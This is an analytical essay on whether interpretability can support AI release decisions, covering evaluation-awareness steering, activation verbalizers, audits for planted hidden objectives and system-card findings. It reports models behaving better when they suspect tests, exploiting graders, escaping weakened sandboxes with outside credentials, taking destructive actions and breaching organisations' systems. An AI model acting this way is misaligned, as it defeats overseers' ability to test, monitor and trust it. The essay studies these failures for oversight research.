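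Some interpretability work explained odd failures. On one geometry problem during training, Opus 4.6 calculated that a triangle's area was 24 but kept writing 48, and gave that as its final answer. The training data wrongly listed 48 as the correct answer, so training had rewarded it. The researchers used an attribution graph, which estimates how features influence one another and the output, and traced the answer to a feature for saying "48". The feature was already active while the model processed the question, which is consistent with Opus 4.6 having memorised the wrong answer. A developer can correct the label after a finding like this, whatever it decides about release.

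Anthropic came closer to using interpretability to support a conclusion about safety when it studied evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. The model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and this moderately affected its behaviour, mainly how readily it went along with misuse. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that evaluation awareness wasn't hiding important problems from its researchers, citing improvements to its tests, its use of interpretability tools, and the model's behaviour in trial deployments.

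### A test with evaluation awareness suppressed

If Opus 4.6 behaves better when it recognises a test, its scores will make it look safer than it is. Anthropic tried to measure this effect by steering the model away from recognising tests and rerunning them, as it had done with Opus 4.5. It computed each steering vector in the usual way, by subtracting activations on prompts that don't indicate a test from activations on prompts that do.

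The vector with the largest effect came from a pair of prompts, one describing the model as being tested through a simulated conversation and the other describing it as having a conversation. Two more vectors came from varied prompts about evaluation, and another came from contrasting a fictional scenario with a real one.

The researchers then subtracted a vector at every layer while the model ran, at a strength of 0.1, where a strength of 1 matched the average length of an activation in the model's middle layer. This was roughly the highest strength that kept garbled or otherwise unusual text to a negligible level. As a control, they steered with vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

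| Test | Result with awareness suppressed |
|---|---|
| Automated behavioural audit | Moderate rise in misaligned behaviour with the "testing" vector, much smaller effects with the others |
| Sabotaging research, framing for crimes, blackmail | Misbehaviour near zero with every vector |
| Helping to mislead a user, flattering a user | Near zero with every vector |
| Questions about practical biology | No significant change in accuracy |

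In the behavioural audit, another language model plays out scenarios with the model under test, and a model scores the transcripts. The largest increases were in cooperation with users' attempts at misuse and with harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives the model. Power-seeking and unprompted deception rose less.

The researchers used the biology questions to check for sandbagging, which is doing badly on purpose to hide an ability. They also suppressed directions associated with refusal, in case refusals were hiding what the model knew. Accuracy didn't change, which is mild evidence against sandbagging, but the researchers used only two sets of questions, and these weren't the dangerous-capability tests Anthropic uses to choose safeguards.

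Anthropic describes the size of the rise in misbehavior in the audit mainly by comparing Opus 4.6 with models it released in 2025. With its evaluation awareness suppressed, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 normally did, but less often than Sonnet 4.5. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison is uneven because the older models' evaluation awareness was not suppressed. Their rates might also have risen if it had been.

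### Why misuse rose

Anthropic offers two explanations. Opus 4.6 may behave better when it recognises a test, in which case it would help with misuse more often in real use than the audit suggests. Alternatively, the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. For example, someone with an implausible story might ask for help finding a former partner's address. The model's activations might represent the story as staged, making a refusal more likely. A real stalker's story could sound just as false and lead to the same refusal. If so, the researchers removed a defence that would also work in real use.

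The steering experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict more misuse when awareness falls. To tell them apart, researchers would need real attempts at misuse, preferably matched with staged ones. If the testing direction were equally active in both, that would favour the idea that it helps the model recognise misuse. If it were active only in the staged attempts, the audit would probably be making the model look safer than it is.

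The vector may also have removed something other than awareness. It came from a single pair of sentences, and the difference between them could include a general suspicion of the user. Subtracting it also shifts every activation by the same amount, even one that contains no sign of awareness. Two results support Anthropic's interpretation. The vector that most reduced written mentions of testing also produced the most misbehaviour, and the random vectors had little effect on either.

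The random controls worked less well on a later model. In tests for Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), one meaningless vector reduced written mentions of testing about as much as the vectors meant to suppress evaluation awareness. A fall in mentions could therefore come from disturbing the activations in almost any direction. Suppressing awareness in Opus 4.8 moderately increased unprompted deception, important omissions and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic suggested that evaluation awareness may make the model modestly more honest and thorough. An outside reviewer objected that this gives little comfort, because users may not get any honesty that depends on the model recognising a test.

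The results near zero are also hard to interpret because the steering didn't fully suppress the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic checked this in the blackmail scenario, one of its more contrived tests, using an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Anthropic applied the oracle to 50 random tokens from each transcript, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether any of the descriptions mentioned awareness of a test. By this measure, awareness was very common before steering and still fairly common afterwards, even though written mentions of it had almost disappeared. The experiment therefore can't establish how Opus 4.6 would behave if it had no internal awareness of being tested.

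Counting a transcript as aware on the strength of one description in 50 also makes false positives likely. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test for 2% of tokens, and its errors were independent, the share of transcripts with at least one false mention would be

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

The measure is therefore better for comparing transcripts before and after steering than for estimating how common awareness is.

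### Translating activations into words

An oracle can produce a fluent description that is wrong. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that partly checks for this. Machine Herald (2026) reports that Kit Fraser-Taliente, Subhash Kantamneni and Euan Ong are the paper's lead authors, and that Anthropic had already used the method in safety reviews of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview before releasing them.

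Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes two models that work in sequence. The "activation verbalizer" turns an activation h into a written description, and the "activation reconstructor" tries to recover the activation from the description alone. If its attempt is ĥ, a natural measure of failure is

error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The intermediate step here is ordinary text that a safety team can read directly, whereas someone has to name the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

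A low error shows that the description carries much of the information in the activation, but some of its statements may still be false. For the patient with swollen lips, the verbalizer might produce "a patient reports swelling after new tablets, and the model suspects an allergy". The reconstructor might need only the part about swelling, so the suspicion could be invented without raising the error. Researchers could delete the suspicion and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. They could also replace "suspects an allergy" with "sees no danger", rebuild the activation from the edited text, patch it into the model and check whether the reply changes. That would test whether the model uses the information, as in ordinary activation patching.

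Some descriptions are easy to check against what the model does next. For example, while Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, the descriptions indicated that it planned to end with "rabbit", which a reader can check by looking at how the line ends. A description of suspicion is harder to check because suspicion has no such obvious outcome.

In one transcript from the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 never wrote that it might be in a test, but the description of its activations included that suspicion. Anthropic found that this method of describing activations also detected awareness of being tested in tests where almost no transcripts mentioned it. The method detected such awareness in fewer than 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai, so it doesn't detect it everywhere.

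This is a better control than the one Anthropic described for the oracle, but contrived scenarios remain a problem. Because the verbalizer is also a language model, if an activation contains the details of an implausible blackmail plot, the verbalizer might infer that the plot is a test and attribute that inference to Opus 4.6. Ordinary conversations rarely contain such plots, so they would seldom expose this error. Real conversations that look staged would be a harder and more informative control. They might also help explain the rise in misuse, since most real conversations contain no attempt at misuse and so can't show whether such an attempt would activate the same suspicion.

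In about 0.1% of Opus 4.8's training episodes, the model wrote about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. Anthropic used a verbalizer to examine activations from a sample of episodes and found signs that the model represented a grader in about 5% of them and adapted its behaviour to exploit the grader in about 0.5%. Anthropic concluded that monitoring written reasoning alone may not be enough to detect this behaviour.

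The relevant comparison is between 0.5% and 0.1%, because knowing about a grader is harmless by itself, but the gap is uncertain. The 0.5% depends on how Anthropic worded the prompt it used to classify the descriptions, and it includes cases the company considers benign. But the researchers sampled only some of the tokens in each episode, so they may have missed cases. The finding gives a developer good reason to re-examine its training tasks, but it doesn't provide a reliable rate of cheating.

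### Searching for problems that researchers have planted

Researchers can test how well auditors find problems by planting one in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to look for it. In a real audit, nobody knows how many problems the model contains, so nobody can tell how many the auditors missed.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's replies during training. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where chocolate didn't belong, because it had learned that reward models gave such recipes higher scores. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three uncovered it using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could only send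 the model messages and read the replies, failed.

The experiment shows that auditors with enough access can find a hidden objective. It is weaker evidence that they needed to look inside the model. The three successful teams could search the training data as well as the model's activations, and either could have made the difference. Even if access had no effect and exactly one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

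*AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing on a larger scale, using 56 models that were each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country. The models don't disclose the behaviour when asked directly. A language model acting as an automated investigator examined each one with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that don't look inside the model, especially those that used another model to generate varied prompts. Some tools produced useful evidence on their own but didn't help the investigator identify the hidden behaviour.

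Planted behaviours were also easier to find when models had learned them from written documents than when they had learned them from demonstrations. A tool's success rate on planted problems is therefore a poor estimate of its success on problems that arise by accident. Still, the benchmark suggests that a developer with limited time should begin with varied behavioural tests and then use internal tools to investigate the results.

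### What happened to each release

Studies of model internals have produced several worrying findings since 2025, but in the cases below Anthropic gives other reasons for its main decisions. Its researchers examined Sonnet 4.5 by comparing SAE features at different stages of training to find those whose activity had changed most. Anthropic later described the result as a dramatic increase in evaluation awareness on alignment tests. The company released the model in September 2025. The same analysis of Opus 4.6 found nothing particularly concerning. For example, features for uncertainty and factual accuracy had become more active on honesty tests, and features for AI in science fiction had become less active on scenarios such as blackmail.

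Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, limiting it to a small group of partners for defensive work. *Section 1: Introduction*, a third-party summary of part of the model's system card, attributes this to the model's powerful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, another summary from the same site, Anthropic's researchers had also used an SAE to find features with names such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". They used gradients, which measure how much a small change in each feature affects an output, to estimate which features influenced the model's behaviour. These findings add to the description of the model, but the stated reason for withholding it was its capabilities.

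Suppressing evaluation awareness in Opus 4.7 reportedly increased deception more sharply than in any earlier generation. Anthropic called this moderately concerning and released the model.

In the June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. The company offered the model for general use as Fable 5, which had stricter safeguards, and to approved users as Mythos 5. Anthropic says it did this because of the model's powerful capabilities. It rated the risk from misalignment as "very low", after correcting an executive summary that had said "low".

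"Awareness" may be too strong a word for such a finding. If a user forbids a model to delete a file, the model's activations will probably represent the prohibition even if no representation of wrongdoing affects its next action. To support a claim of awareness, researchers would have to show that the signal depends on more than the words of the prohibition, and that changing the signal changes the action. The weaker finding still has some value to a developer because it makes it less likely that the model failed to register the rule, which would call for a different remedy.

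Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) puts the analysis of the model's internals under the heading "Reliability of this assessment", which fits the analysis's role as a check on the behavioural tests. To support the company's favourable view of the model's alignment, the executive summary cites the results of the behavioural audit and monitoring of the model's use by staff, but no interpretability results.

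Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low" before it released Mythos 5.1 in September. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Over the preceding months, worrying signs from the models' internals had not led the company to change its published estimate.

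The estimate stayed at "low" for Opus 5.5 later that month, according to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026). Anthropic's customer announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), again gives the behavioural audit as the evidence on alignment. The company calls this audit its most comprehensive alignment test.

### The argument behind the risk estimate

Anthropic publishes its overall reasoning separately from the cards, in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). The report breaks the argument into numbered claims, much like a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One claim is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Anthropic supports this claim with experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, an examination of the actual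 training, and the alignment assessment. Findings about a particular model's internals mostly bear on the alignment assessment. One limitation the company lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

That limitation has become more important. Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released with Fable 5.2 in November 2026, said more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspected it was being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes this makes the model's behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The company says it also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability research.

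Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, one of its best results. Training may have made Mythos 5.2 more careful, or it may have become better at recognising this kind of test. Opus 5.5 had a similar rate, 3.3%, but expressed suspicion less often, which is some evidence against the second explanation. Repeating the scenarios while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested would be a more direct check, provided that random vectors left the rate unchanged.

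In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic updated its argument that this model's risk is low. The company accepted that greater capabilities had weakened the support from the alignment assessment, but said its conclusion was overdetermined, meaning it had more support than it needed. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk is low, but worries that if Anthropic only explains how each model differs from the last, it may keep using an argument long after it has stopped being convincing.

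If the release decision was overdetermined, meaning Anthropic would have reached the same conclusion with a weaker alignment assessment, the interpretability findings in that assessment probably didn't decide the release. They may still have affected smaller decisions, such as which training tasks to repair.

### Outside scrutiny

People outside Anthropic usually test its models by observing their behaviour. METR (2026), a non-profit research organisation, tested Opus 5.5 over ten business days before release, through the same kind of interface customers use to send prompts. It studied whether the model might greatly accelerate AI research, and explicitly didn't assess the model's alignment. This kind of test can't confirm a developer's claims about activations.

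Apollo Research, another evaluator, was more cautious than Anthropic about evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. It warned that this awareness limited what tests could establish about whether the model was aligned. Anthropic in effect responds by listing other evidence, including the suppression test. But that test left much of the awareness in place, so it only partly addresses Apollo's objection.

The reviewer of the Opus 4.8 card raised a related problem with the grading. Anthropic used Opus 4.7 to summarise training transcripts and score parts of the assessment, and models from the same family may share blind spots. Anthropic acknowledged that some scores might inherit the grading model's biases, and tested whether graders favoured work attributed to Claude. The reviewer answered that this test would detect favouritism but not shared mistakes. The objection also applies to some interpretability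 work, since Sonnet 4.5 graded the oracle's descriptions of Opus 4.6. Human readers could grade a random sample of those descriptions with little effort.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agrees with releasing that model but thinks Anthropic's process is breaking down and isn't on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5. He bases this criticism on what Anthropic disclosed, and other companies disclose less. In *GPT 5.5*, he calls OpenAI's card for that model stingy compared with the cards for Mythos and Opus 4.7. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, he describes Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro as a brief overview that mentions some tests without giving their results, which he says Anthropic's card also does to a lesser degree.

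The length of what a company publishes is a poor measure of how much it looks inside its models. Google DeepMind, for example, has published detailed error rates for its Gemini probes, but these don't measure whether Gemini itself behaves differently when it is being tested. A clinic comparing suppliers can't assume that the company with the fewest published problems has the safest model, because a company that searches more thoroughly will tend to find more problems.

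Researchers can use incidents to check findings from simulated tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) groups further cases by what Claude did. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier. Researchers could replay such transcripts through the same model and look for the signals they had interpreted as awareness of wrongdoing in Mythos 5. If those signals were just as strong when the model broke no rule, that interpretation would be hard to defend.

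## The arguments for and against resting a deployment decision on interpretability

Anthropic used interpretability to examine several of its recent models before releasing them, but its published reasons for releasing them came mainly from other tests. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks a "brain scan" for AI models will probably become a key part of testing and deploying the most capable ones. As he describes it in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), the scan would be highly likely to find many kinds of problem, including a tendency to lie and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. A developer would scan a model, train it to fix any problems found, and scan it again.

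Critics doubt that any scan could justify a release. Part of this dispute comes from confusing the use of a finding with resting a decision on it. A decision rests on a finding if the developer could no longer justify the decision without it. A developer uses a finding if it could change the decision, and for that the finding has to meet a much lower standard.

### The argument for

The argument for using internal evidence goes like this:

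1. Models that behave identically in tests can work by different mechanisms.
2. Some of those mechanisms would lead to different behaviour in deployment.
3. Internal evidence can tell the mechanisms apart.
4. So a deployment decision should use internal evidence.

Hardly anyone disputes that different mechanisms can produce identical test results. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give an example from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On some popular datasets, models could often answer correctly after seeing only one sentence of the pair, because they picked up clues in the wording. A model that compared the two sentences could have earned the same score.

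But researchers discovered this shortcut by hiding a sentence, without looking inside any model. So a critic can accept that mechanisms differ and still prefer to look for the differences with better behavioural tests. Lee and colleagues reply that people often find such flaws by chance or intuition, because somebody has to think of hiding the sentence. They hope internal methods will reveal shortcuts that nobody has thought to test for. They also mention a later study, which found that models trained on both sentences don't necessarily use the one-sentence shortcut even when it is available, so knowing that a shortcut exists doesn't show that a given model uses it.

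When a model relies on a simple shortcut, a difference in mechanism can easily lead to different behaviour in deployment. A triage model that responds to swelling after new tablets will fail a patient with a bee sting. The claim is more contentious when the worry is deception. Amodei compares testing a model for deceit by observing its behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may tell you something, but you can't rely on it. He also conceded in 2025 that nobody had solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power in truly real-world settings, and attributed this to our inability to catch a model thinking such thoughts. He may be right, but evidence would also be scarce if such behaviour were rare.

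Most of the serious objections concern whether internal evidence can distinguish one mechanism from another. Lee and colleagues want to use it for this, but their argument is conditional ("If we trusted interpretability"), and they give three reasons not to trust much of it yet. Changing a supposed feature often alters several behaviours. The same change can affect similar inputs differently. Several features may influence one behaviour, with no principled way to say which is the real mechanism. They also describe a case in which researchers found a feature for refusing requests by training an SAE on chat conversations, but the feature failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

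They ask that interpretability claims be falsifiable (a test could prove them wrong), reproducible (other runs and similar inputs give the same result) and predictive (they tell us what the model will do on new inputs). Their ratings of four families of methods are not encouraging:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
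| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These are the researchers' judgements, not experimental results. A "maybe" for a whole family also covers evidence of widely varying quality, since a probe with matched messages and random-network controls is much better evidence than one without them.

Philosophers have raised a related objection about findings on what a model believes or intends, which would matter most for safety. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for mapping internal representations onto beliefs, desires and intentions are "too fragile" to settle whether models have such states. They propose combining mechanistic tools with severe tests of how a model behaves in many realistic contexts. For instance, if a direction in the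 activations represents an intention to deceive, the model should behave as a deceiver would when its audience, incentives and chances of being caught change.

Researchers need behaviour to work out what an internal signal means, which weakens the idea that internal evidence is independent of behaviour. The signal can still be useful. People calibrated the first thermometers against things they could already observe, such as melting ice, and then used them to measure temperatures they couldn't judge by touch. But they had good reason to think that mercury expands in much the same way everywhere. Researchers have no comparable assurance that a direction keeps its meaning across contexts, as the refusal feature illustrates.

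On the other side, a commenter on a 2025 forum post by Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made the more practical point that companies put far more effort into making a commercial model sound friendly than researchers put into the models they build for experiments. Asking a model about its goals may therefore work well in a laboratory but badly on a real product. If so, the case for examining a model's internals is stronger for real products than the experiments suggest.

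### When the reason itself matters

Sometimes a decision depends on how a model reached an output, even if the output is fine. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The English doesn't specify the doctor's gender and Spanish requires one, so the translation is acceptable. The model may have used the masculine because it is the default in Spanish, or because it associates doctors with men. An accuracy score can't distinguish between these reasons, because the translation counts as correct either way.

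Some laws make the same distinction. Some forbid certain decisions based on characteristics such as sex, and others require a lender to explain why it refused a mortgage. Amodei cites mortgages as a case where opacity is a legal barrier to using AI at all.

Behavioural tests can detect much of the gender bias in translation. A researcher could replace "doctor" with "nurse" in hundreds of sentences and see whether the gender in the translation changes. If it does, the model is using the profession to choose the gender. Lee and colleagues accept that patterns across a test set can reveal bias, and claim only that a reliable internal explanation could detect it in a single translation. Detecting bias in a single case would matter to a person challenging a mortgage refusal, for whom an average over many decisions is of little use.

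So the argument supports using internal evidence where it has passed suitable tests, and neither Amodei nor Lee and colleagues claim more than that for today's methods. In a 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He estimated that it would take five to ten years to become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI. He also opposed making scans compulsory at the time, because it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do.

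### The argument against

The argument against relying on a clean scan is shorter:

1. Explanations of a large model cover only part of it.
2. The unexplained part may contain something that matters.
3. So finding no dangerous mechanism doesn't show that there is none.

Amodei's own figures support the claim about coverage. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024, but he believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On those numbers, Anthropic had found about 3% at most. In the discussion of Nanda's post, another participant estimated that the best explanations accounted for only 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they were meant to explain. The 60–80% in Barez and colleagues' survey is higher, but it concerns behaviours that people had already chosen to study, and a scan for hidden faults has to cover other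 behaviours too.

It is harder to say how much the unexplained part matters. Readers of the post discussed the difficulty of proving a negative, and whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough to rule out deception. Researchers can't settle this with a percentage alone, because a small mechanism can do a lot of harm. If they understand 99.99% of a model with a million components, 100 components remain unexplained, and those might be enough to implement a rule such as "write insecure code when the year is 2024".

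In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) expects that, without major breakthroughs, neither interpretability nor behavioural tests will be highly reliable for superintelligent systems. By highly reliable he means perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He accepts that scans will miss things, but he doesn't conclude that developers should rely on behaviour instead. He used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, because a clever deceptive model could say whatever its developers wanted to hear but would find it much harder to fake its "thoughts". He now thinks this argument holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either.

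The argument against scans shows that a clean scan doesn't prove a model has no faults. It doesn't settle how much evidence a clean scan provides, so it isn't a reason to dismiss interpretability altogether. A model that passes every behavioural test may also hide a fault, and nobody concludes that developers should stop testing.

### Stand-in models

Coverage isn't the only problem, because researchers often explain a copy of the model instead of the model itself. In one common approach, they train a sparser network to imitate each MLP layer, put the imitations in place of the originals, and trace how features influence one another in this stand-in. Attribution graphs of the kind Anthropic used on Opus 4.6's wrong geometry answer usually come from such a procedure. If f is the original model and g the stand-in, then for any input x

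f(x) = g(x) + error(x)

The explanation covers g. Researchers can restore the original answer on a particular input by adding the error back, but the explanation then includes a term that nobody has interpreted.

Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of such proxies among the field's open problems, and false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among its risks. A small average error can create this false confidence. Suppose the stand-in for the triage model recommends the same action as the original on 99.9% of a million messages and a different action on the other 1,000. If one message in 1,000 describes an emergency, there are also 1,000 emergencies, and the stand-in could differ from the original on every one. Researchers should therefore measure fidelity separately on the messages that matter most.

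Perfect agreement on outputs wouldn't be enough either, because a stand-in might reach the original's answers by different steps, as with the two ways of computing "exactly one of A and B". Its predictions would be correct until somebody relied on them to edit the original.

To get around this problem, one reader of Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. That part would then be the product, so it would no longer matter whether it matched the original. For the clinic, this would mean deploying g and testing it as a new model.

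Replies in the same discussion raised two difficulties. First, the features in a stand-in may not mean exactly what their labels suggest, and the exact strength of each feature can carry information missing from the labels, so the part researchers think they understand could still contain something they would object to. Second, understanding 99.9% of a model might require a very long list of small rules, each sensible by itself, with no guarantee about what they do together. A stand-in would also have to perform nearly as well as the original, or nobody would want to use it.

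### What an alarm is worth, and what a clean result is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a particular serious fault. Suppose also that a scan would detect the fault 60% of the time if present, and raise a false alarm 5% of the time if absent. These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones for any frontier model.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the fault and 900 wouldn't. The scan would find 60 of the faults and miss 40. It would also raise 45 false alarms and correctly clear 855 models. This gives

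P(fault after an alarm) = 60/(60 + 45) ≈ 57%

P(fault after a clean result) = 40/(40 + 855) ≈ 4.5%

An alarm makes the fault more likely than not, while a clean result lowers its probability from 10% to about 5%. If the developer delays any model with more than a 20% chance of the fault and releases only those below 1%, it would delay this model after an alarm but couldn't release it on a clean result alone.

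The result depends heavily on the scan's error rates:

| Faults detected | False alarms | Chance of fault after an alarm | Chance of fault after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 57% | 4.5% |
| 60% | 1% | 87% | 4.3% |
| 60% | 30% | 18% | 6.0% |
| 99% | 5% | 69% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 40% | 21% | 0.9% |

Reducing false alarms makes an alarm much more convincing but adds little to a clean result, which is strong evidence only if the scan detects nearly every fault. In the bottom row, the clean result is the more useful of the two, just as a very sensitive smoke detector is reassuring when silent but often goes off without a fire. So the scan's error rates determine which result is more informative.

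There is good reason to expect interpretability to be more reliable when it finds a suspicious mechanism than when it finds none. Researchers who find such a mechanism can delete it, patch it into other runs and write new inputs that should trigger it. Most false alarms should fail some of these checks. Researchers can't run similar checks on a mechanism that nobody has found.

An alarm that hasn't been through such checks deserves much less weight. A feature with a sinister name may respond to single words, and a probe may have learned the style of the test scenarios. For findings like these, a false-alarm rate of 30% seems at least as plausible as 5%, and at 30% the fault would still be improbable after an alarm. An alarm is also less likely to be correct when the fault is rare. If the chance of a fault were 1% before the scan, an alarm from the first scan in the table would raise it only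 to about 11%.

Clearing a model also requires evidence about the scan's detection rate. To bring the risk below 1% after a clean result, with 5% false alarms, a scan must detect about 91% of faults. To bring it below 0.1%, it must detect about 99.1%. The developer could estimate the rate by planting faults in other models and scanning them. If the scan missed none, the developer would need 34 planted faults to support the 91% figure with 95% confidence, and roughly 350 to support the 99.1% figure. The planted faults would also have to be as hard to find as natural ones, and the auditing experiments with planted behaviours give little reason to assume that.

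### One layer among several

Nanda concludes that interpretability should be one layer in a "defence-in-depth strategy", and wants developers to build the best set of imperfect checks they can. Other checks he finds promising include having a second model read the first model's written reasoning, editing that reasoning so the model believes it has concluded that it isn't being tested, and questioning many copies of a model separately to see whether their answers agree. He would probably prioritize monitoring written reasoning over interpretability for the powerful but not superintelligent systems that are likely to come first.

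The arithmetic shows why he wants "de-correlated" signals. If a second check has the same error rates as the first scan but its mistakes are independent, two clean results lower the chance of a fault from 10% to 1.9%, and a third independent check lowers it to 0.8%. If the second check always gives the same result as the first, the chance stays at 4.5% however many times the developer runs it. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass every behavioural test, so ten clean behavioural results might be little more evidence than one. An internal check could help a great deal even with a mediocre detection rate, provided it doesn't miss the same faults.

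That condition also needs testing. If researchers built a probe from the transcripts that the behavioural tests had flagged, the probe might well miss what the tests miss.

In December 2025, Nanda's team at DeepMind based its research on a similar attitude. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards work that researchers can check on today's models. The team chooses a proxy task, which is an objective, measurable problem connected to a safety goal, and judges a method by whether it helps with that task. Nanda's example was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, in which simple steering had worked better than complex methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described himself as "a big convert to probes", a boring technique that works.

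This policy is sensible and has led researchers to simpler and better monitors. But it works better for raising alarms than for clearing a model for deployment. A developer can test a probe that flags requests about weapons, because experts can label the requests. There is no equivalent test for a method meant to show that a frontier model has no hidden faults, because nobody knows which frontier models have none. The closest substitute is to test the method on models with planted faults, which again raises the doubt about whether natural faults are as easy to find.

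In *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he no longer thinks interpretability can guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, and that he doesn't think anything else can either.

### Are most neurons understandable?

In his essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had badly underestimated how understandable neural networks are. If he is right, the claim that explanations cover only a small part of a model may soon be out of date.

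For years, most researchers have believed that single neurons (the individual numbers inside a network's layers) seldom have a single meaning. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons because it has more concepts to represent than neurons. In 2020, Cammarata helped to make one example famous, a neuron in InceptionV1 (an image-recognition model from 2014) that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

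He now thinks the neuron responds to V shapes. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that other pointed things, such as bullet trains and pool-table corners, activate it too, while round shapes inhibit it. A 30 October revision of the essay clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalisation. A neuron at first detects one thing, then comes to detect related things during training. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Mowshowitz quotes another case from a frontier language model, in which a neuron fired on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Cammarata decoded the addresses and found that they contained words beginning with "pr".

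In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. (A pole seems to be one direction of a neuron's activity, so a neuron whose activity can be positive or negative has two.) Another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* also gives figures for GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of them. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

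An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" thought people might remember the work as a major moment in scientific history, while many interpretability researchers thought it was merely fine. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Nanda called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still looked to him like mixtures. Mowshowitz considers the work an important contribution but warns against reading the figures as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, since they come from different models and different standards.

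The doubt is about what counts as understanding a neuron. Sampling error is a smaller concern, since for 70% of 500 neurons the 95% interval runs from about 66% to 74%. Dean Ball, a writer who works at OpenAI and was among the enthusiasts, unintentionally illustrates the difficulty in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, among other things, and suggests that they are all made in Italy. A determined person, or a language model told to find a common theme, could probably find one in almost any list.

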